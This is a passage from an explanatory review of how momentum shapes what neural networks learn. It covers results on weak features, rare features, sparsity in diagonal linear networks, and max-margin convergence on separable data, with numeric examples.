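The theorem requires momentum with a much longer memory than is normally used to train networks. It sets 1−β to about 1/d, again ignoring logarithmic factors, so β is about 0.9999 when d = 10,000. At β = 0.9, the factor 1/√(1−β) is only about 3, but c has to grow a hundredfold. The proof also assumes full batches, cubic units and fixed output weights.

The gain in overall accuracy can also be tiny. It is at most about μ, which shrinks as d grows, and the training set contains only on the order of log log d weak examples.

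A simulation suggests that the mechanism also works in less extreme settings. With d = 30, 20,000 training examples and β = 0.9, both methods fitted the training data and did well on new strong examples, but only momentum did well on new weak ones.

If this explanation is correct, momentum should help mainly on examples where a shared feature is weak, and the benefit should disappear if strong and weak examples share no feature. A general preference for flat minima does not imply either prediction. The results on shuffled images support the first, although the large gain on normal images needs a further explanation, such as natural variation in how clearly the images show their features. Jelassi and Li did not test the second prediction by varying how much the two groups share. They leave language models, and the combined effect of momentum and gradient noise, to future work.

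Momentum can also help with rare features. In the linear model of Everett and Paquette, common words limit how fast the model can learn rare ones. Let κ be the frequency of the most common word divided by that of the rarest. To reduce the error by a fixed factor, plain SGD needs at least about κ/4 steps and tuned momentum about √κ/4. For κ = 10,000, this is about 2,500 steps for plain SGD and 25 for momentum.

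However, both methods need the same minimum number of training examples, up to a constant factor, so momentum reduces the number of steps but not the amount of data required. In Jelassi and Li's problem, by contrast, momentum gives a better network from the same data.

### Sparse solutions in diagonal networks

Momentum can also change the solution when steps are small. Papazov, Pesme and Flammarion (2024), in *Leveraging Continuous Time to Understand Momentum When Training Diagonal Linear Networks*, approximate full-batch momentum by a continuous path that satisfies

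λw″ + w′ + ∇f(w) = 0, with λ = η/(1−β)²

where w′ is the velocity of the parameters and w″ their acceleration. This is the equation of a ball rolling downhill with friction. The learning rate and momentum factor affect the path only through λ. For example, η = 0.001 with β = 0.95 and η = 0.004 with β = 0.9 both give λ = 0.4. The two runs should therefore follow the same path, the second twice as fast, even though their effective learning rates are 0.02 and 0.04. In experiments on diagonal networks and a small ReLU network, the test loss did depend mainly on λ.

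In their diagonal networks, each coefficient is a product uv. Gradient flow preserves the imbalance Δ = |u² − v²|, and a small Δ favours sparse solutions. Papazov and colleagues prove that momentum reduces Δ, provided that it never reaches zero during training. For small λ, they estimate

final Δ ≈ initial Δ × exp(−λ × total squared slope)

where the last quantity adds up, over the whole path, the squared slope of the loss with respect to that coefficient. When the true relationship is sparse, momentum should therefore give better predictions than gradient flow.

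The proof guarantees this only for very small λ. The main experiment used 20 examples with 30 inputs, five of which mattered, and an initial Δ of 0.0001. The guarantee then requires λ to be below roughly 0.00002, which at β = 0.9 means a learning rate below about 0.0000002. In practice, momentum also helped at much larger values of λ. The best value lay outside the range the proof covers, and results got worse again above that value. The effect was clear only when the inputs had a non-zero average.

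Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Momentum in Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow*, found that heavy-ball and Nesterov momentum both act as if training had started from smaller parameters, which favours sparsity. But the solution also depends on the first gradient, because momentum carries it into later steps. This dependence can make the solution less sparse and cancel the benefit.

On a test problem with 40 examples and 100 inputs, scaling the data down, which makes the first gradient smaller, increased momentum's advantage. In another test, momentum helped when the starting values of u and v were very different, but the advantage disappeared as they became more equal. The advantage also fades as the learning rate approaches zero. Plain gradient descent might achieve similar sparsity by starting from smaller parameters, but it would then begin close to a saddle point, where the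 gradient is almost zero and progress can be slow.

Sharpness appears in neither proof, but diagonal networks are a poor test of whether smoothness matters because their flat solutions also tend to be sparse. The coefficient of the hidden penalty on steep gradients, λ(1+β)/4, depends on the settings in almost the same way as the sparsity effect. Both groups' experiments on these networks used sparse true coefficients, so the two explanations predict the same benefit. Separating them would require a model whose sparse solutions are not the flat ones.

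### Linear models

Momentum does not affect the final solution in ordinary linear regression. With more coefficients than examples, many sets of coefficients fit perfectly, and gradient flow ends at the one closest to its starting point. Papazov and colleagues cite a proof from 2000 that momentum ends at the same point if the coefficients start at rest. Each gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so both methods can move the coefficients only along combinations of those inputs. The curvature is the same everywhere in this problem, so no solution is flatter than another.

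A similar result holds for linear classifiers when a straight boundary perfectly separates the two classes. The logistic loss never reaches zero on such data, because lengthening the weight vector always reduces it further. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction of the weights nevertheless converges to that of the max-margin solution, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

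In *Does Momentum Change the Implicit Regularization on Separable Data?*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021) proved that training with momentum approaches the same boundary, with full or random batches and for any fixed β below 1, if the learning rate is small enough. For full batches, they first show that the loss plus a multiple of the squared length of the last step never increases, which forces the gradients towards zero. They then show that after t steps the weights stay within a fixed distance of ln(t) times the max-margin solution, so their direction approaches that of the max-margin solution as ln(t) grows.

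But ln(t) grows very slowly, from 6.9 after 1,000 steps to 13.8 after a million, so the theorem allows momentum to affect the boundary reached when training stops. Sharpness can't be used here to tell a wide margin from a narrow one, because it tends to zero in both cases as the weights grow along any direction that separates the classes.

These theorems do not conflict with Jelassi and Li's result. A straight boundary also separates the classes in their problem, but their network's cubic units make the training loss non-convex, so different optimisers can reach different solutions.

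Momentum can matter even for linear classifiers if the optimiser rescales its gradients. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) covers methods such as SignSGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient component. The paper proves convergence without momentum only for large batches, and the final margin falls short by an amount that depends on the batch size. Momentum makes convergence possible with small batches if β is high enough.

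For example, suppose one parameter has a slope of 3 on one batch and −0.5 on each of three others. The average slope is 0.375, so the parameter should decrease. SignSGD without momentum decreases it once and increases it three times, which moves it the wrong way overall. A long enough running average of the slopes is positive, so its sign gives the right direction. Momentum helps here by averaging out noise. Full-batch training rules out that explanation for Jelassi and Li's image classifiers.
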